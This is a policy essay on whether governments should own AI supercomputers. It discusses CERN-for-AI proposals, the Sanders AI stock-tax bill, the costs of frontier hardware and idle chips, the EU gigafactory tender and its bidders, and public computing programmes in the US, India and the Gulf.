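CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed pooling resources for AI in a similar way. The most detailed European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. Its first report on the subject, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing infrastructure.

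At the time, the European Union's eight shared supercomputers contained about 32,000 AI chips, many of them old. The Union's newer AI Factories programme capped spending on computing at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, while companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. CFG therefore wanted a new institution with one hub for researchers and one to five for computing.

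CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, the blueprint that followed, proposes an institution to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust. The institution would study how models work internally and why they fail, turn promising methods into advanced systems, and develop applications and hardware. Some programmes would fund outside teams, as the American defence research agency DARPA does, while in-house teams would do the work that needed more security or closer collaboration.

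The institution would be a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research programmes with partners. EuroHPC, which manages the EU's shared supercomputers, already has this form. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, and two expert boards would advise on the mission and on decisions to enlarge or release models. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join from the start. CFG expects funding from public money, company contributions, licences and the rental of computing capacity. The rental income suggests that the institution would own machines, although the first report refers only to ensuring access to them.

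Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses the same name for a very different plan. CFG would add a European developer to the existing ones, whereas Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants a growing coalition of countries and companies to merge their leading efforts into one civilian project. The project would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable attackers, then work out how to make advanced AI safe, and only then pool its resources to build more capable systems. Finally, it would share the benefits worldwide, often through weaker versions of the models.

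Brundage's safety argument requires the merger but not public ownership of the machines. A merged project far ahead of everyone else would have room to slow down. He suggests that companies might share power and physical security provided by the government while keeping separate chips for their own use. He would put major decisions to a wide range of countries and interests, and perhaps give some to randomly chosen citizens, to prevent one group from controlling the result. He admits that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy, that distrust between the United States and China is a serious obstacle, and that he has no settled answer on military use.

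CFG's plan is easier to start because it doesn't need American companies to join, but it does less for safety. A new European developer can't slow the others down, and it might add to the race. Some advocates of international limits on AI would therefore prefer to start with a treaty that forbids the most dangerous systems, and then create an agency to verify compliance. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants that it does not own. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for such a body. An inspection agency would provide better oversight than a shared laboratory if the countries with the largest machines agreed to let inspectors in, but it wouldn't help a country that had lost access to a foreign model.

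Other critics doubt that Europe needs its own frontier model. Writing two days after the Anthropic order, Garicano and Grimm (2026) argue in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that Washington probably wanted to shut the models down for everyone and used export controls because they were the easiest tool. They expect later restrictions to be narrower, and think Europe can make a cut-off less likely by becoming a customer too valuable for American companies to lose. They also recall Quaero, a 2005 Franco-German attempt to build a rival to Google. The two countries disagreed, Germany started its own project, and both efforts had ended by 2013.

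Being a valuable customer, though, offers little protection when a government acts on national security grounds. The June order cut off Anthropic's paying customers worldwide, even though this cost an American company money. A European machine would offer firmer protection for as long as it ran, but it would probably contain American chips, and the US government could block the sale of replacements.

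Governments might need only a fallback model. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that a coalition of middle powers pay for a shared model one or two steps behind the frontier and publish its weights. No foreign supplier can withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded, and a good free alternative would also limit what the leading companies could charge. CFG, by contrast, would stop publishing its models as they became more capable.

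The value of a fallback model depends on how much worse it is than the best one. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that most organisations would lose little by using a model six months old, because their main difficulty is reorganising work around AI. A tax authority that uses AI to flag fraud, for example, must still justify every decision and hear appeals. Garicano and Grimm think the loss could be large, since a slight advantage can decide a lawsuit, a trade or a contest between firms. Both could be right about different users. A hospital or ministry that needs continuity could manage with an older model, but a cyber defence agency facing attackers with the newest one might not. To serve users who can manage with an older model, a government needs enough domestic capacity to run a good model, which is much less than training the best one would require.

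### Public shares in AI companies

In the United States, the dispute over public ownership in 2026 has mostly concerned companies rather than machines. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

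The senator's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would pay out $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person in the country. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions they thought harmful. The office adds that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if their value fell. This is only partly true because, although the public would not have paid for the shares, a fund that holds half the stock would bear half of any drop in its value.

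President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, though the ones he has discussed are voluntary. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, cites a report that Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, opposes it. Sacks said he could "almost support" the Sanders plan as a punishment for executives who had frightened the public with talk of mass job losses. But he warned that government ownership would speed up a merger of state and corporate power, and that officials could use AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour.

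Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects both government ownership and what he calls "soft" nationalisation through shares. He argues that officials would start choosing which firms and technologies succeed, and that companies would compete for political favour. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares and came to protect the airlines from competition. He also points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. With similar influence over an AI company, officials could press it to change what its models tell the public. Thierer would prefer broad taxes and general regulation.

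The US Steel case supports his claim that even a limited stake gives politicians real influence. His arguments apply less well to a public supercomputer that operates alongside private ones. It would not give officials a vote in private companies, and people who distrusted its models could use others. Sacks's fear of a central government AI would apply if the state used the machine to build a model for the whole population, but much less if the state only gave researchers time on it.

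A stake under the Sanders bill would not give the public ownership of a supercomputer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the machines they use, so Amazon, Oracle and other owners would keep those machines even if the public held half the shares in both companies. The bill would also require companies that have both AI and other businesses to separate the two, and the terms of each separation would determine which part kept the data centres. Even if the AI company kept them, the machines would belong to the company, not its shareholders. The commissioners could vote against a plan to sell or enlarge them, but a public laboratory would still need a contract to use the chips for a month.

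## What ownership costs and what governments buy instead

A frontier-scale machine would cost a government far more than any supercomputer it has bought for science. The US government ordered Frontier and El Capitan for about $600 million each. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus, the leading machine of March 2025, cost $7 billion. They also found that the cost of the leading machines had grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. If that continued for another five and a quarter years, the leading machine of June 2030 would cost

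$7 billion × 1.9⁵·²⁵ ≈ $200 billion

for hardware alone. It would need about two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the hardest of these to find, and think companies may respond by spreading training over several sites.

The trend seems to have held so far. Colossus cost about $23 million per megawatt. At that rate, the hardware at New Carlisle, the largest known site in November 2026, would cost about $24 billion, compared with the $20 billion the trend predicts. This is only a rough check because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which have different costs.

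Private spending is growing on the same scale. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion also covers warehouses, offices and many separate data centres. Amazon's budget for that year alone is larger than the projected cost of the leading machine in 2030.

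Rich states can find such sums when they want to. The Apollo programme cost the United States more than $250 billion in today's money, and the proposed budget for a European "CERN for AI" was €30–35 billion over three years. But a particle accelerator can stay useful for decades, whereas the performance of the leading AI supercomputer has doubled every nine months. At that rate, a government machine that matched the leader on opening day would have a quarter of the leader's performance 18 months later, so the government would have to keep buying hardware to stay at the frontier.

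A public machine also doesn't have to match the largest one. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year while cost grew 1.9-fold, so each dollar bought about a third more computing every year. At that pace, a government that waited two years could buy the equivalent of Colossus for about $4 billion. Many governments could afford that, but they would need enough work for the machine.

### The cost of idle chips

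Most of the cost of an AI supercomputer comes before anyone uses it. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips costs €5 billion and the owner writes it off over five years, or 43,800 hours. The cost per useful chip-hour, before power and staff, is then

€5 billion ÷ (100,000 × 43,800 × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the available hours in which the machine does useful work. At 90% utilisation, a chip-hour costs about €1.27. At 30% it costs €3.80, and the owner would do better to rent chips at €2 an hour. If the chips are obsolete after three years instead of five, even 90% utilisation gives a cost of €2.11.

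Electricity adds much less to the cost. Colossus needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At an assumed €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost €0.15 an hour per chip, so switching off idle chips would save little.

China has had this problem on a large scale. Local governments backed hundreds of AI computing centres, many of them in remote areas with cheap power. Reuters reported in July 2025 that utilisation was about 20 to 30%, and that the central government was planning a network to sell the surplus. Earlier that year, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of new capacity was unused. These figures are rough because they come from industry sources and the Chinese press, not from a systematic survey. At 20% utilisation, a chip-hour in the example above would cost €5.71.

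Public ownership was only part of the cause. Private investors also built centres in the hope of subsidies or quick profits, and some had little experience of running them. Many sites were too far from their customers for services that need fast replies. Isambard-AI is publicly owned and runs at more than 90% of capacity, though it is much smaller and most of its computing time is free of charge. A government has to find users before it orders the chips, which is harder for a larger machine.

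### Europe's gigafactory tender

The European Union has tried to leave most of this risk to private builders. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, already oversees 19 "AI factories", which combine computing time with free support for start-ups and smaller firms. Their most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven much larger "AI gigafactories". Private consortia would build and run them, though public entities may join a consortium.

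The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which made the programme possible, requires governments to at least match any additional EU money for gigafactories. The regulation let the EU either help pay for the hardware or promise to buy computing time, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a European digital-policy group. The EU chose to buy computing time, which makes it an anchor customer.

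EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into two groups, or lots. Chip numbers in the table are minimums in H100-equivalents.

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchase per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU purchase per site, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

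The EU will also pay no more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. A large site would therefore have to spend almost €5.9 billion on that infrastructure to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost "at least" €4–5 billion, so many sites may get less than the maximum.

The advertised total is €30 billion, including €20 billion from private investors. Only the first phase has firm EU funding, and its seven purchases total €1 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which governments had not yet agreed on when the tender opened. With the firm money alone, Europe could end up with four sites barely larger than JUPITER and three less than twice its size. Even after expansion, the tender would require only 600,000 H100-equivalents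 across the seven sites, fewer than Meta's Prometheus had in May 2026, though bidders may build more at their own expense.

Public bodies would get a useful but limited amount of computing time. At a large site, the EU and the host country would together spend at least €400 million in the first phase. Spread over five years at €2 per chip-hour, that would buy 40 million chip-hours a year, or about 11% of the site's capacity. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, this is enough for nearly 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year, almost three times the estimate for training GPT-4. The real amount could be lower because the tender also covers software and support.

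The public buyers might still struggle to use their 11% of the hours for one large model. The operator has to try to provide a single block of chips for exceptionally heavy work, but only on a "best-efforts basis", and it also has commercial customers to serve. An owner can clear its machine for a national project, whereas these buyers have to negotiate. They also agree the price in advance, so they could overpay in later years if newer chips make computing cheaper.

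The EU would have more control over the sites than an ordinary cloud customer has, without owning them. European entities or citizens must control the lead company, and European law must govern the site's core operations. A public governance body would have to approve major changes in ownership and any access by foreign users that raised security concerns.

The tender lets hyperscalers act as anchor customers, keep control of the services they run on their part of the site, and offer those services outside the general sovereignty conditions. Open Future's main objection is that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory viable are likely to be the ones whose dominance the project is supposed to reduce. Public money could then help build data centres for Amazon or Microsoft.

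The tender offers some protection against this. Its rules on screening users also cover the hyperscalers' part of each site, and bidders that start with a few large customers must have a dated plan for attracting more European ones. But a hyperscaler that has signed a long lease will be hard to replace, and a consortium with loans to repay has little reason to try. Excluding hyperscalers would make the sites more European and probably harder to finance. A fixed limit on their share of the capacity would have been a reasonable compromise.

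Open Future also questions whether Europe will need computing on this scale. If European firms mostly adapt existing models, many smaller sites may serve them better. Even if they do use the gigafactories, the chips will be American, Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware. The tender encourages bidders to introduce European chips in the second phase but doesn't require it.

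### Who is bidding

Tenders for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. EuroHPC JU has not confirmed that explanation. On 5 November, it updated its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), extending the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, and keeping 3 December for large sites. It also told bidders to resubmit any tenders they had already submitted, but did not say whether there were any.

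An absence of bids in October would prove little, since consortia have no reason to submit billion-euro tenders three weeks early. The repeated delays are better evidence of difficulty. On 30 November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a Europa Press report, cited unnamed sources saying that bidders for large sites now had until 30 December. The Commission still expected to choose the winners in early 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites should begin operating within 18 months of selection, or by the second half of 2028.

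Several groups have announced plans for AI gigafactories. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. According to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million for the first phase. That is the minimum for a large site. Spain has secured another €50 million for the second phase, a sixteenth of the amount needed to match the maximum EU purchase. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

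Deutsche Telekom is less certain. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the company had expected public bodies to take 30 to 35% of a gigafactory's capacity, but that under the tender they would take at most 10 to 15%. That is close to the 11% calculated above. Bernhard writes in *Ausverkauft* that Höttges also said operators would have to reserve 60% of capacity for public bodies, leaving expensive chips idle, and that his investors couldn't finance a site on those terms. This complaint is harder to assess, because the purchasing limits alone don't imply such a large reservation.

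Telekom opened a smaller AI data centre in Munich in February 2026 at a cost of about €1 billion. It sold all the capacity within months and is now spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips. Siemens and Daimler Truck use the site, and researchers are training a German language model there. Bavaria's premier praised it as an investment without state money, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. The sales suggest that Europe has unmet demand at the scale of 20 megawatts. The private builders are being asked to take the risk that there isn't enough demand for seven sites several times that size.

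### American, Indian and Gulf programmes

The US Department of Energy has begun to share machines with their suppliers. In October 2025 it announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build two systems at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia chips and the smaller Equinox. AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would supply two others, Lux and Discovery, to Oak Ridge in a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money. Under the AMD partnership, a department official told Reuters, the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the hardware and capital, and the two sides would share the computing power.

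Such a deal could give government scientists the use of a much larger machine than their budget would buy. Its value depends on how the partners divide the time and who decides when both want the whole machine, and the October announcements did not settle either point. Hosting a machine gives the department leverage, since it controls the site and the power supply, but does not make it the owner.

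The following month President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His executive order told the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, which can also include commercial cloud systems. The order is mainly a plan for using public and private capacity together. It did not provide new money or require the government to own all the machines.

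India leaves ownership to private suppliers. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved cloud companies offer their chips to researchers, start-ups and public bodies, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost. By late 2025 the scheme listed about 38,000 chips, at an average subsidised price of roughly ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. Because the government subsidises use, it doesn't pay for idle chips. But if suppliers can find better-paying customers, the government has to raise the subsidy or accept less capacity.

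The Gulf states have more money and fewer domestic users. G42, which has close ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, is building the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and sells computing to foreign and domestic customers. Both countries need American permission to fill their sites with chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

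| Programme | Who provides most of the capital | Who owns the machines | Who gets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Private consortia | The consortia, some with public members | Public bodies for a guaranteed share, other customers for the rest |
| US partnership machines | Companies and the Energy Department | Depends on the contract | The department and its partners |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | The same companies | Approved users at a subsidised price |
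| Gulf campuses | State-backed companies and their partners | Mostly state-backed companies | Foreign AI companies and domestic users |

### What the companies want

AI companies generally ask governments for help with costs, power and permits, and some also support public ownership. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres and servers. A few days later OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" the company's borrowing, meaning taxpayers would cover some losses if the company couldn't repay. She withdrew the remark after strong criticism.

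Sam Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that made bad decisions. He said the only loan guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for chip factories in the United States. He thought it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, as long as they received the profits. He suggested a national reserve of computing power, with the government deciding how to use it.

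This is a clearer endorsement of public ownership than most politicians have given, though OpenAI could gain from it, because a government with a large machine would need models to run on it and OpenAI sells models. But a public buyer would compete with OpenAI for scarce chips, so the statement wasn't purely self-serving.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, a July 2025 policy paper, focused on electricity. It estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and asked for faster permits, new transmission lines and the use of federal land. These measures would make private supercomputers easier to build but wouldn't give the state any computing time on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has urged every country to own the production of its intelligence. Nvidia sells chips to both public and private owners, so he benefits from any policy that adds buyers.

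Smaller European companies have a stronger interest in who runs the machines. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 such companies, supports the gigafactories because it doesn't want European firms and researchers to depend only on foreign suppliers. Its members need affordable computing time on machines under European control, which a private European operator could also provide. Bidders may face higher costs. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission now wants more powerful chips, which pushes consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models.
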